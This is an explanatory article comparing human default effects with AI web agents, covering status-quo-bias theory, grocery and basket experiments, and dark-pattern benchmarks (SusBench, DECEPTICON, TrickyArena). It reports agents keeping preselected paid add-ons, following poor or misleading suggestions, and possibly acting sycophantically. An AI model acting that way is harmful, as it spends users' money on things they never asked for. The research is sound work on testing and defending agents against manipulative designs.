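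| Wording beside the prefilled number | Rise in the taking game | Rise in the contributing game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preselected; you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Prefilled; you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Wording affected these models' choices, but the results don't show that the models were following advice. Presenting the default as a suggestion from "the system" strengthened it in the taking game, as the advice explanation predicts, but calling the number "prefilled" strengthened it just as much without recommending anything. In the contributing game, the default was weaker when presented as a suggestion than with the plain wording. Only the invitation to choose freely had the same effect in both games.

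### Treating the preselected option as already one's own

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. If the traveller sees the preselected insurance as already hers, which researchers call *endowment*, unticking the box means giving up her cover, and saving £14 may not seem enough to make up for it. If the box starts empty, the £14 is the loss and the cover is the gain.

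Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured the difference by asking students to imagine running a consulting firm that could move offices at the new landlord's expense. On a common scale, students whose firm was in the older building would accept an average rent increase worth 10.1% to move to the newer one, while those already in the newer building demanded an average cut worth 22.4% to leave. The students valued the same difference between the buildings about twice as highly when they stood to lose it.

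Participants also favoured the status quo in questions with no obvious gains or losses, such as choosing the colour of a car, so loss aversion may contribute to the bias but can't be necessary for it. In the meta-analysis, defaults that looked like the status quo had effects 0.31 larger than the others, but the difference fell just short of significance under a stricter calculation.

Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson and colleagues proposed the division into ease, endorsement and endowment that the meta-analysis used. To look for endowment, they had people choose between a cheap, inefficient incandescent light bulb and a more efficient one, and recorded what came to mind. They theorized that people consider the default first, and that finding reasons for it makes it harder to think of reasons for the alternative. When the researchers changed the order in which people considered the two bulbs, the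 default effect became weaker.

An agent owns nothing and won't feel the loss of the insurance. It could still reproduce the effect by imitating how people write about things they have, in which case it should keep "your current cover" more often than "preselected cover". But a user may have chosen her current policy for a good reason, so the request would have to make clear that she never chose it.

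The order of reasons could affect an agent even if it has no sense of ownership. A model that writes out its reasoning generates each sentence based on the ones before it, so starting with the benefits of insurance could make it more likely to leave the insurance box ticked. Developers can test this by having the agent first give the reasons to untick the box. If it then unticks the box more often, the order of its reasoning had helped keep the box ticked.

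### Not noticing the box

Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that in ordinary life people may not recognise that there is a decision to make. A traveller who doesn't see the box can't weigh its costs, treat it as a recommendation or feel that she owns the cover.

The Afghan experiment tested whether inattention explained the default effect by reminding people. The first payday, when some employees probably noticed an unexpected deduction, prompted 22 of 943 to change their rate. Later text messages gave each employee's current rate and the number to call, but very few people changed their rate in response. Inattention therefore explains little of that default effect. It probably explains more at a checkout, since some buyers in the pilot experiment by Posner and colleagues never noticed their purchase.

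An agent can miss a box because its scaffold left it out of the input, or it can receive the word "checked" and act as though the word weren't there. A bright colour or a larger label might help a person notice the box, but it wouldn't help an agent that reads only text. For that agent, adding one missing line to the text might solve the problem.

To separate inattention from the other causes, an experimenter can put the box in full view and ask the agent, before it pays, which options are selected. If it answers wrongly, it has failed to read the page. If it answers correctly and still pays for unwanted insurance, the cause is something other than inattention. The question may draw attention to the box, so the experimenter would have to measure the failure rate in separate runs without the question.

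### Meaning to do it later

Some people intend to change a default and never get round to it. Blumenstock and colleagues explain this with *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive immediately. Let *v* be the eventual benefit of switching, *c* the effort it takes, and β the factor by which a person shrinks everything that isn't immediate. Switching today and switching tomorrow are then worth

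today: β*v* − *c*

tomorrow: β*v* − β*c*

Suppose *v* = 100, *c* = 60 and β = 0.5. Switching today is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and switching tomorrow is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so the employee decides to switch tomorrow. The next day the numbers are the same, and she puts it off again. With β = 1, switching is worth 40 on either day, and she has no reason to wait.

Blumenstock and colleagues measured employees' impatience (β) by having them choose between sums of money paid at different times. Employees near the impatient end of the range (β = 0.67) were 9 percentage points more likely to be at their default two months into the study than those near the patient end (β = 1.36). The link held after the researchers accounted for salary, education and other differences, but impatience alone explained only about 1% of the variation in who stayed at the default.

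If people keep defaults because they procrastinate, a very unsuitable default can leave them better off than a mildly unsuitable one. Choi, Laibson and colleagues show this in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, a theoretical paper that predates their study of nine firms. A procrastinator may put up with a slightly unsuitable savings rate for years but will change a terrible one.

Procrastination can't explain why an agent keeps a default when it finishes a booking in one session, because it has no immediate discomfort to avoid and no later day on which to act. It also can't explain why a person buys insurance at a checkout, since she has to decide before she pays. An agent might still plan to review the extras at the end and then press Pay before doing so. That would be a mistake in carrying out its plan, and moving the review earlier should fix it without a deadline.

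A subscription page that promises "you can change this at any time" could mislead both people and agents. A person may postpone changing the default, while an agent may treat the choice as unimportant even though nothing will bring it back to the page before the subscription renews.

### Not wanting to be responsible for a change

Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that people regret a bad outcome more when it follows from a new action than when it follows from doing nothing. If the traveller unticks the box and then breaks her leg, she may blame herself more than if the box had started empty and she had left it that way. In organisations, reversing an earlier choice can also look like an admission that the choice was poor.

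With most defaults, doing nothing also keeps everything as it was, so people who keep a default may be avoiding action or avoiding change. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated the two by describing situations in which things would change unless someone acted. People still tended to prefer doing nothing, which suggests that some apparent preference for the status quo is a reluctance to act.

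That reluctance can't explain every default, because some defaults work even when people have to act to get them. *Do green defaults reduce meat consumption?* (Meier, Andor and colleagues, 2022) reviewed sixteen default interventions in places such as canteens and restaurants. In many of them, diners still had to order or at least confirm the default meal. Nearly all the studies found the default reduced meat consumption. Meier and colleagues thought ease and implied recommendation were the most likely reasons, but they inferred this by comparing studies and did not test it directly.

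Like those diners, an agent on the airline's page can't avoid acting, because it has to press Pay to buy the insurance. But it might still treat paying as the action its user requested and unticking the box as an extra one. An experiment could replace the ticked box with two buttons, "Keep insurance" and "Remove insurance", with the first marked as preselected. If reluctance to act caused the mistake, the mistake should disappear, because either choice now takes one click. An agent following the airline's advice would still press "Keep insurance".

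### What an agent lacks, what it could copy, and what it may have instead

An agent doesn't get tired, own things or expect to have more free time tomorrow, so explanations that depend on these can't carry over directly. A long task may still produce something that looks like fatigue if an instruction such as "no extras" is many pages back by the time the agent reaches the checkout. Repeating the instruction might help in that case, though rest would not.

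Agents could, however, copy the behavior that human motives produce without having those motives. Their models learn from text by people who recommend standard settings, defend what they own and advise against changing something that works. Cherep and colleagues suggest *sycophancy* as another possible cause, though they did not test it. Training on human approval can teach a model to go along with what someone appears to want at the expense of accuracy. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether their models were anchoring on the number, following an instruction or repeating a pattern from their training data.

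Their experiment shows how easily a similar pattern can mislead. The human and model results have two features in common:

- Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula gives the status quo a larger relative advantage when there are more options. The models, too, followed a prefilled number more when they could answer anything from 0 to 30 than when they had only three possible answers.
- In the formula, options that few people would otherwise choose gain the most. Similarly, in the taking game with the plain wording, a default added 0.58 to the probability of an answer that was not the model's own favourite, but only 0.25 to that of its favourite.

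Effort is a natural explanation of the first result in people, since more options take longer to compare. It doesn't explain the result in models, because the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models and read each model's answer probabilities directly, so keeping the default saved no deliberation. The second result is partly arithmetic, because the share of an answer that a model already gives 80% of the time can rise by at most 20 percentage points. Agents could therefore show both results without sharing any of people's reasons for keeping defaults.

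An agent may also have a reason of its own for leaving the box ticked. It may treat every setting that the user didn't mention as outside its task, and the user gave a destination, a date and a price but didn't mention insurance. Developers have good reasons to encourage this habit, since few users want an agent that changes their account preferences while booking a flight, but on the airline's page it costs the user £14 for insurance.

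This hypothesis makes distinctive predictions. An agent with this habit should leave an unmentioned box as it found it, whether ticked or empty, so it should miss useful free options as well as accept unwanted paid ones. Telling it "no extras" should help a great deal, but that wouldn't confirm the hypothesis, because firm preferences weaken default effects in people too. A better test is to tell the agent that it is responsible for every option on the page, but not what the user prefers. If it then starts questioning the insurance, it had been leaving the box alone because it didn't consider the choice its responsibility.

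Several causes may operate on the same page, so an experimenter needs to change one condition at a time. For each explanation, the table lists the conditions that should make a default stronger and a result that would count for or against that explanation.

| Explanation | What should strengthen the effect in people | What should strengthen it in agents | Observation that would tell it apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
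| Effort | Long terms to read; many screens before a refusal | A tight step limit; training that rewards short runs | The effect disappears when looking and switching are free |
| Implied recommendation | Trust in whoever set the default | A "recommended" label; a source that seems to have authority | The effect disappears when the page says that a lottery set the default |
| Endowment and loss aversion | A feeling of already having the option | "Your current cover", if the agent copies human writing | "Your cover" is stickier than "preselected cover" although the user never chose either |
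| Inattention | Small print; distraction | A box outside the screenshot or missing from the page text | The agent cannot say which options are selected |
| Procrastination | Immediate effort, a delayed benefit and no deadline | Nothing, within a single session | A deadline makes people switch and leaves agents unchanged |
| Reluctance to be responsible | Likely regret or blame after a change | Instructions that warn against unrequested changes | The effect disappears when keeping and removing each take one click |
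| Setting seen as outside the task | No close equivalent for someone choosing for herself | A request that never mentions the setting | The agent questions the default once the request makes it responsible for every option |

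## Experiments that change only the default shown to an agent

An experimenter can measure a default effect in agents by giving many of them the same request and page, and changing only what the page preselects. In September 2026, Halimeh and colleagues reported such an experiment in the simulated grocery store mentioned earlier. Agents bought a product about nine times in ten when the store preselected it, compared with half the time when the store preselected nothing.

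### Six groceries for a dinner with friends

Every agent received the same request. The user was planning a meal for friends, still needed a few products, and wanted the agent to visit the online supermarket, learn about the products and "select your preferred product in each category". The store had a tab for each of six categories (tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta). Each tab showed two products side by side, with a picture and a short description. After choosing one product per category, the agent reached a summary page where it could still change its selections. The researchers recorded the selections it confirmed.

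A third of the agents shopped in a neutral version of the store. Another third saw one product in each category already selected, and the rest saw one product in each category labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction.

The neutral baseline is 50% because each product was the target for half of the agents. Without that balance, an agent's own preferences could be mistaken for a default effect. If every agent preferred the first of the two coffees and the store always preselected it, they would all choose the default even if preselection had no effect.

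The agents ran on six models, a flagship and a smaller, faster model from each of three companies. They operated the store through Browser Use, the same open-source scaffold that Guo and colleagues tested on live websites. Half of the agents on each model ran with the *reasoning setting* off and half with it on high. This setting controls how much step-by-step reasoning a model produces before it acts. Each combination of model, reasoning setting and store version had 100 agents, for a total of 3,600 agents and 21,600 choices.

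### Percentages and odds

Agents chose the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning off and about 86% of the time with reasoning set to high. These are estimates for a typical agent, from a statistical model that pools all the agents. A plain average of the separate estimates for the six AI models is lower, at about 90% and 81%.

The margins of error are only a point or two wide, but the 3,600 agents are repeated runs of six models. The narrow margins mean that these six models would probably behave much the same if run again, but they are weaker evidence of how other models would behave.

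Halimeh and colleagues report most of their comparisons as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

An agent that picks the target product 50% of the time has odds of 0.5/0.5 = 1, and one that picks it 92% of the time has odds of 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. The odds ratio is the odds with the preselection divided by the odds without it. Across both reasoning settings it was 8.70, which would take an agent from 50% to about 90%. It doesn't mean that agents became nearly nine times as likely to buy the product.

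Odds ratios are useful here because many results are close to 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% is only five percentage points, but it halves the number of agents that reject the default and roughly doubles the odds of keeping it. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping a preselected product (odds ratio 0.51).

### What more reasoning changed, and in which models

The average fall of a few points conceals very different results for the six models.

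| Model | Kept the preselected product, reasoning off | Kept it, reasoning high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (flagship) | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (small) | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (flagship) | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (small) | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (flagship) | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 100% | 99.3% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate with high reasoning was 48%, about what it would have been if the store had preselected nothing. This model accounts for almost two thirds of the drop in the plain average. The rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also fell by more than chance would easily explain. The reasoning setting had no clear effect on the other three models.

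For the two Claude models, that lack of effect is weak evidence, because switching the setting off may not have stopped them from reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues checked the setting separately by asking each model to count letters, as in "How many w's in 'waspbewwy'?" Models usually need to go through a made-up word like this letter by letter to count correctly. Both Claude models got every question right at both settings. With the setting off, Haiku 4.5 broke the word into letters in all of its visible answers and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 87%, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4.

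GPT-5.4-mini's score on the letter-counting test rose from 33% to 96% when the researchers turned reasoning on, the largest gain of any model, but it kept preselected groceries just as often as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash already scored 98.6% on the counting test without reasoning, yet its shopping changed the most. So how much reasoning improves a model's accuracy on one task doesn't predict whether it will make the model reconsider a default. A model can reason at length about how to complete the checkout without comparing the preselected item to the alternatives.

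High reasoning had the opposite effect on the satisfaction labels. Agents chose the labelled product about 96% of the time with reasoning off and 98% with it on high. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence instead of removing it. However, an agent that reasoned well could also rely more on ratings and less on preselections without being biased in either case. A satisfaction rating is information about a product, so an agent with no other reason to choose would be sensible to use it, and a bare preselection provides much less information.

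The result for preselection also can't be extended to manipulative design in general, because tests that pool many kinds of dark pattern suggest that agents have more trouble when they reason more.

### Small models and flagships

Preselection affected the small models much more than the flagships. The odds ratio was 15.94 for the three small models together and 4.64 for the three flagships. If a model would otherwise choose a product 50% of the time, those ratios mean that preselecting it raises the rate to about 94% for the small models and 82% for the flagships.

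Within each company, the smaller model kept the preselected product more often than the flagship at both reasoning settings. The gap was proportionally wider with high reasoning. With reasoning off, the odds ratios were about 18 for the small models and 7 for the flagships, and with high reasoning they work out to about 14 and 3.

The order of the ratios is more reliable than their exact values. Claude Haiku 4.5 raises the figure for the small models because it almost never rejected a default, which makes its odds very large and hard to estimate. Gemini 3.5 Flash lowers the figure for the flagships. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted the difference and leave it for later work to confirm. With three models of each kind, they also can't separate the effect of size from other differences between a company's flagship and its cheaper product.

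The satisfaction labels influenced the flagships more than the small models, with odds ratios of about 108 and about 18 respectively, so small models are not simply more suggestible. A developer who replaces a flagship with a smaller model therefore has reason to retest how the agent handles preselected options, but can't assume that the results for other kinds of influence will shift in the same direction.

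The companies have since released stronger flagships than these three. If the trend from small models to flagships continues, newer models may keep defaults less often. Halimeh and colleagues also warn that companies update models without changing their names, so even an agent running one of these six models may behave differently now.

### The same groceries bought by people

The store closely copies one that Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues (2021) built for *Who can be nudged?*, an experiment on German adults. Participants imagined that they had invited friends to dinner and were missing the same six kinds of groceries, but they didn't buy any food. The researchers had tested the products beforehand to make sure people liked the two in each category about equally. They ran the experiment twice, with 519 people and then with 1,042, and paid each person €0.50 for about ten minutes.

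The store had no neutral version. Ingendahl and colleagues balanced products in the same way and compared their results with 50%. They report default effects of 0.51 in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second, measured in *log-odds* (the logarithm of the odds). This means people kept the preselected product about 62% and 61% of the time.

The balanced design lets us convert these results into the gap between opt-out and opt-in that most human studies report. If people choose a product 62% of the time when the store preselects it, they choose it about 38% of the time when the store preselects its rival. That gap of about 24 points can be compared with the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found. The last column expresses the same gap as Cohen's *d*.

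| Who was shopping | Kept the preselected product | Gap between preselecting a product and preselecting its rival | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, first experiment | 62% | 25 points | 0.5 |
| People, second experiment | 61% | 23 points | 0.5 |
| Agents, reasoning off | 92% | 84 points | 2.0 |
| Agents, high reasoning | 86% | 72 points | 1.6 |

The human effect is a little below the meta-analysis average, and the agents' effect is three or four times as large. A developer who used the human experiment to predict how agents would behave would have greatly underestimated the effect for five of the six models and overestimated it for Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning.

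The comparison is imperfect because the people shopped in German and the agents in English, and only the people answered two questions to show they had read the instructions. Neither difference seems likely to explain a gap this wide.

Ingendahl and colleagues tested whether people who enjoy effortful thinking resist defaults better. They measured this trait, called *need for cognition*, with a questionnaire. In the first experiment, people with a fairly high score (one standard deviation above average) kept the preselected product about 58% of the time, compared with about 67% for people with a fairly low score. The result was barely statistically significant, and it did not reappear in the second experiment, which had twice as many participants.

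The second experiment also included a human condition that more closely resembles the reasoning setting. Some participants learned before shopping that they would have to explain their choices in writing to a panel of experts. They spent an average of 181 seconds in the store, compared with 148 for the others, and later wrote explanations about twice as long, but they kept the preselected products just as often.

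The instruction may have been too weak to change how people chose, since participants who expected to explain their choices remembered the products hardly any better than the rest. White and colleagues, however, gave participants either two seconds or plenty of time, and found that most of the default effect disappeared when people weren't rushed. A developer could not have predicted from either human result that extra reasoning would remove the default's effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash but leave its effect on GPT-5.4-mini unchanged.

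The relative strength of recommendations and preselection also differs between people and agents. In the human experiments, a customer recommendation worked about as well as a preselection, with no reliable difference between them. For the agents, the satisfaction label was clearly stronger, with odds of following it about four times the odds of keeping a preselected product. When the human experiments applied both to the same product, people chose it about 70% of the time. Shops often combine the two, for example by preselecting a plan and labelling it "most popular", but Halimeh and colleagues did not test the combination on agents.

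### Keeping a product that nobody objected to

The 92% is not an error rate, because the user stated no preference and any of the 64 possible baskets satisfied the request.

The experiment does show how often a preselection changes the choice an agent would otherwise make. In the neutral store, agents chose the non-target product half the time. With the target preselected and no reasoning, they chose it only 8% of the time. The preselection therefore changed at least 42 of every 50 choices that would have gone to the non-target product, or 84%. This calculation uses the earlier formula for the minimum rate of being misled, (*k* − *w*)/(1 − *w*), but replaces the user's wish with the agent's own choice. For people in the same store, the minimum is about 25%.

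An agent may have had little preference between the two products in each category, since people found them about equally attractive. An agent with no preference between two pastas loses nothing by keeping the preselected one, and it saves some clicks. On a real grocery site, the preselected product might be the one the user bought last time, which would be a good reason to keep it.

The grocery store also differs from the airline's payment page because the user needs milk. The agent has to buy some to finish the task, and a preselected milk meets that need, whereas travel insurance completes no part of a request for a flight. This difference could make an agent more or less likely to keep the insurance than the milk. It might remove the insurance because nobody asked for it, or keep it because it leaves alone every setting the user didn't mention.

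A small change to the request would turn the grocery store into a test of being misled. The user could say that one guest is lactose intolerant, and the store could preselect ordinary milk next to a lactose-free one. Some agents might buy the wrong milk even with nothing preselected, because they misread a label, so the experimenter would need four groups:

| | Nothing preselected | Ordinary milk preselected |
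| --- | --- | --- |
| User states no preference | The agent's own taste | The default effect |
| User needs lactose-free milk | Ordinary mistakes | Ordinary mistakes plus those that the default causes |

The difference between the two cells in the bottom row would be the harm done by the default. It could be close to zero, even for a model that keeps 92% of preselections when the user has no preference. People resist defaults better when their preferences are firm, and a dietary need is among the firmest grocery preferences. The difference could also be large, if the model treats a filled-in category as finished and never compares the product with the request. The published results are consistent with both possibilities.

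### A default that was worth accepting

Text-only experiments have no web page, so they remove the chance that an agent fails to see the default. The resource games of Montero-Porras and colleagues were text-only, as was the basket game that Cherep and colleagues gave to eight models in 2025. The basket game is also scored, so researchers can tell whether following the default was a good choice.

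The game and its human results come from Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths's *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023). The table shows the value of each prize type but hides how many prizes of each type a basket contains. Opening a cell deducts two points.

The default is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, so it isn't always the best one. Suppose an A prize is worth 23 points and a B prize 7. Basket 1 contains 4 A prizes and 8 B prizes, worth 148 points. Basket 2 contains 7 A prizes and 3 B prizes, worth 182. Basket 1 is the default because it has 12 prizes and Basket 2 has 10. A player who spends eight points to open all four cells and then picks Basket 2 scores 174, which is 26 more than she would get by accepting the default. But she can't know before opening the cells that doing so will raise her score.

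Offering the default basket raised how often people chose it from 51% to 88%. With the same offer, GPT-4o and several other models chose it about 100% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to people, at about 90%. The average scores show how much the default helped or hurt each player.

| Player | Average score without the default | With the default | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
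| People | 160.9 | 174.9 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.6 | 175.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 | 16.8 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 | 20.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 | 36.6 |

Choosing baskets at random earns about 150 points. Without the default, Claude 3 Haiku did no better than random choice, and GPT-4o mini did worse because it spent so much on opening cells. With the default, four models earned exactly the same amount, as they would if they accepted it in every game. The weakest models gained the most because almost any advice was better than their own choices.

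Cherep and colleagues call the models "hypersensitive" to the default, which is fair compared with people, but it is less clear that the models were making a mistake. The instructions called the default the "recommended" basket and truthfully explained that it would pay the most if all prizes were equally valuable. A player who trusts an honest, well-explained recommendation should accept it often, particularly when checking costs money. Asking the models to think step by step did not remove their sensitivity, and given the scores, there was no strong reason it should have.

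The default in these games was meant to help. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) had earlier described a decision as a series of steps that each carry a penalty. A person's net reward is the value of her choice minus the penalties for the steps she took to learn about it. They looked for changes to a page that would increase that net reward. In their experiment, lowering the penalty for opening the most useful cells led people to better choices with less work. An airline that preselects insurance has a different goal, so an agent that learned to trust defaults in games like these would do badly on the airline's payment page.

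The offered basket was hardly a default in the sense used for preselected boxes, because a player who did nothing did not receive it. Each model had to make an explicit call to accept or decline, and both answers took the same amount of typing. The game therefore measures how models respond to an offer labelled as the default, which is closer to a pop-up with "Yes" and "No" buttons than to a box that is already ticked.

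### When the offer was a poor one

In other games in the same study, following the computer's suggestion gave no advantage. In one, the computer picked a basket at random and drew attention to it with a message such as "Consider basket 5 - it has 6 B prizes!" The message was true, but it reported the basket's largest number of prizes of any one type, which made an average basket look good. With six baskets to choose from, a player who ignored the message would choose that one about 17% of the time. People chose it 37% of the time, and the models between 62% and 99%.

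In another version, the computer suggested a new basket after the player had picked one. People switched about a third of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often switched even when the new basket was worse. The Claude and Gemini models and o3-mini switched to a worse basket less often.

This time, following suggestions lowered GPT-4o's score. People earned about 171 points with or without suggestions. GPT-4o matched them without suggestions but earned less than 159 with either kind, losing at least 12 points by following poor suggestions. In the first game, it had gained 17 points by accepting a good default 100% of the time. Only the games with worse offers revealed that it wasn't telling good offers from bad ones.

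In a game where the computer made one type of prize cheaper to inspect, people inspected that type less when it was worth little, while the models kept opening the cheaper cells.

The late suggestions also help to separate two tendencies that a preticked box combines, keeping the current selection and following a suggestion. A model with a status quo bias would have kept the basket it had already chosen. The three GPT models switched, so they seem to have been following the computer's latest proposal. If agents built on such models behaved the same way on the airline's page, they might buy more insurance policies when shown an empty box with a message such as "Consider adding insurance" than when shown a ticked box with no message. These models are now old, and the grocery experiment can't establish whether newer ones would respond this way, because its satisfaction labels carried information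 that a sales message would not.

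## Tests on realistic websites: do agents and people fail on the same designs?

The grocery experiment could not show how often a default leads an agent to buy something its user doesn't want. Three *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents, more closely resemble the airline's payment page. Their websites preselect protection plans or add warranties to the basket without asking while the agent is buying something else. People also did the tasks in two of the benchmarks, and in both, people and agents often kept these extras. But the two benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether the designs that mislead people most also mislead agents most.

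### Protection plans added to live shops

Guo and colleagues built their benchmark, SusBench, on 55 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Domino's. Their browser extension recognises a particular page, such as a product page, and adds a dark pattern to it. An AI model drafted the code for each of the 123 dark patterns from a description and a simplified copy of the page, and at least one researcher corrected each draft until it looked and worked like part of the site. Each dark pattern appears in one to three tasks, for a total of 313 tasks.

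One preselection template puts three options below the "Add to cart" button: a protection plan at $19.99 a year, another at $9.99, and no plan. The $19.99 plan is selected by default. A shopper who only wants a power supply has to notice the list and change the selection.

The researchers told 29 people they were in a simulated shopping experiment and did not mention dark patterns. Each person did 10 to 20 tasks. In interviews afterwards, 25 said they had believed the additions came from the websites. Five agents also attempted the tasks. Three were Browser Use running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were Anthropic's own agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's agent. These companies have since released much stronger models.

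People avoided preselection 44.1% of the time, and the agents avoided it 13.3% to 36.7% of the time. Across all nine types of dark pattern, the scores were nearly equal, at 67.5% for people and 62.4% to 68.3% for the agents. Guo and colleagues made pairwise comparisons of the people and the five agents on each type and found no significant differences. They suggest that agents could stand in for young, well-educated shoppers when researchers test manipulative pages. For preselection, however, the benchmark was too small to show whether people and agents differ.

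### The small numbers behind the percentages

The published percentages come with error margins, which make it possible to work out roughly how many encounters there were. The standard error of a share *p* measured over *n* encounters is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

All the counts in this table are reconstructed from the rates and their errors. For people, for example, a rate of 44.1% with an error of 8.5 points fits 15 avoidances in 34 encounters.

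| Shopper | Avoided preselection | Encounters | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 15 | 34 | 44.1% |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 11 | 30 | 36.7% |
| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 27 | 33.3% |
| OpenAI's agent | 7 | 29 | 24.1% |
| Anthropic's agent | 6 | 32 | 18.8% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 30 | 13.3% |
| All five agents | 37 | 148 | 25.0% |

The agents together kept 75% of the preselections and people kept 56%. If every encounter were independent, that 19-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 37 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

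The encounters were not independent. Some of the 29 people must have met more than one preselection, and all five agents did the same 35 or so tasks. A well-hidden preselection probably misleads several agents, particularly the two that share a model. In the worst case, the 148 agent encounters carry little more information than 30 would, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

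The published test was even less likely to find a difference, because it compared people with one agent at a time and corrected for 135 such comparisons. Repeating it with the reconstructed counts suggests that even an agent that kept all 30 preselections would not have differed significantly from people. The lack of a significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that agents and people are equally easy to mislead with a preselection. The best guess from these data is that the agents were somewhat easier to mislead.

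The comparison could have been affected by the fact that participants were not shopping for themselves, so they may have checked the options less carefully than they would at home. Some instructions may also have made it correct to keep a preselected option. The pizza order that tells the agent to keep the default options may be one example, though Guo and colleagues don't say which dark pattern accompanied it. If three of the preselection tasks had such a clause and every agent obeyed it, dropping them would raise the agents' avoidance rate only from 25% to 28%, so these instructions probably had little effect on the average.

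### Hidden extras on generated and archived sites

The second benchmark, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), found a much wider overall gap between people and agents. It has 700 tasks, 100 of which use real web pages, archived so that they would not change. An AI model generated the websites for the other 600. Human checkers rejected almost 70% of the generated candidates because the dark pattern didn't work, the task was impossible or the design repeated another one.

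Each task has a goal, such as buying a bouquet for less than $30, and a dark pattern that the shopper can avoid while still reaching the goal. The researchers recorded separately whether the shopper reached the goal and whether the dark pattern worked. If an agent buys the right bouquet with an unrequested vase, they record that it reached the goal and that the dark pattern worked.

Cuvin and colleagues recruited 200 people online, who completed 600 tasks on the generated sites and 1,000 on the archived pages. The agents attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 15 steps. On the generated sites, the dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time and on the agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time.

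This table compares *sneaking*, the category closest to the preticked insurance box, with *social proof*, which covers testimonials and messages about what other customers are buying. Four of the models ran in the same simple scaffold, and the other two in the scaffolds named in the table.

| Shopper, generated sites | Misled by sneaking | Misled by social proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 54.5% | 17.7% |
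| o3 in Browser Use | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Magnitude | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Sneaking misled people more than any other category did, and it was the only category in which any agent did better than people. The 8-point difference between people and GPT-5 could be chance. The human figure comes from about 100 attempts, so its error should be about 5 points. The paper gives 2 points, which is the error for all 600 human attempts together.

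The sneaking category also combines preselected add-ons with items that the shop adds to the basket and fees that appear only at checkout. A shopper can untick a box but may have to leave the site to avoid a hidden fee. Cuvin and colleagues count preselected premium options separately, under *forced action*, a category that also includes compulsory accounts. So no single figure in DECEPTICON measures preselection alone.

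### A warranty nobody chose

Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal for a benchmark called TrickyArena. They could switch each of 14 dark patterns on or off, which they couldn't do on live websites. One of these patterns is the automatically added warranty. Like the ticket site's cancellation insurance, it has no box to untick.

The researchers ran six agents through 88 combinations of task and dark pattern, three times each, with one dark pattern active at a time. All six agents used GPT-4o in these runs, which produced the 41% average mentioned earlier. Three of the agents also ran on other models, and averaged 51% with GPT-4o, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

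Agents fell for sneaking designs, the category closest to the warranty, 33.9% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five categories. Skyvern fell for 74.1% of these designs, Browser Use for 59.3%, DoBrowser for 48.1%, WebArena for 11.1%, Agent-E for 3.7% and VisualWebArena for none. These percentages are consistent with only 27 runs per agent. Still, such a wide spread among agents with the same model shows that the scaffold can matter as much as the model.

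Some of the rates are low because the agent never reached the dark pattern. The warranty can mislead an agent only at checkout, so an agent that fails to get there counts as having avoided it. The WebArena and VisualWebArena agents completed only 30.8% of their tasks even with no dark patterns, compared with 76.3% for Browser Use.

TrickyArena had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have kept the warranty more often. It does show that where preselection ranks depends on which other designs are tested. The most effective category in TrickyArena was obstruction, in which the site makes an action harder than it needs to be. Obstruction was also the most effective category, on average, for the agents in DECEPTICON, but SusBench doesn't include it.

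### Two rankings

A developer using human results to choose which designs to test would care more about whether those results rank the designs correctly than about the exact percentages. GPT-5 appears in both SusBench and DECEPTICON, so it gives the most direct comparison. SusBench's less familiar categories include *false hierarchy*, which makes the promoted option look like the main button, and *confirm-shaming*, which words the option to decline so that the shopper feels guilty choosing it. DECEPTICON's *misdirection* category covers both of these and trick questions.

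| Design | People misled | GPT-5 misled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **SusBench** | | |
| Hidden information | 82.4% | 91.4% |
| Preselection | 55.9% | 63.3% |
| Trick wording | 53.3% | 57.1% |
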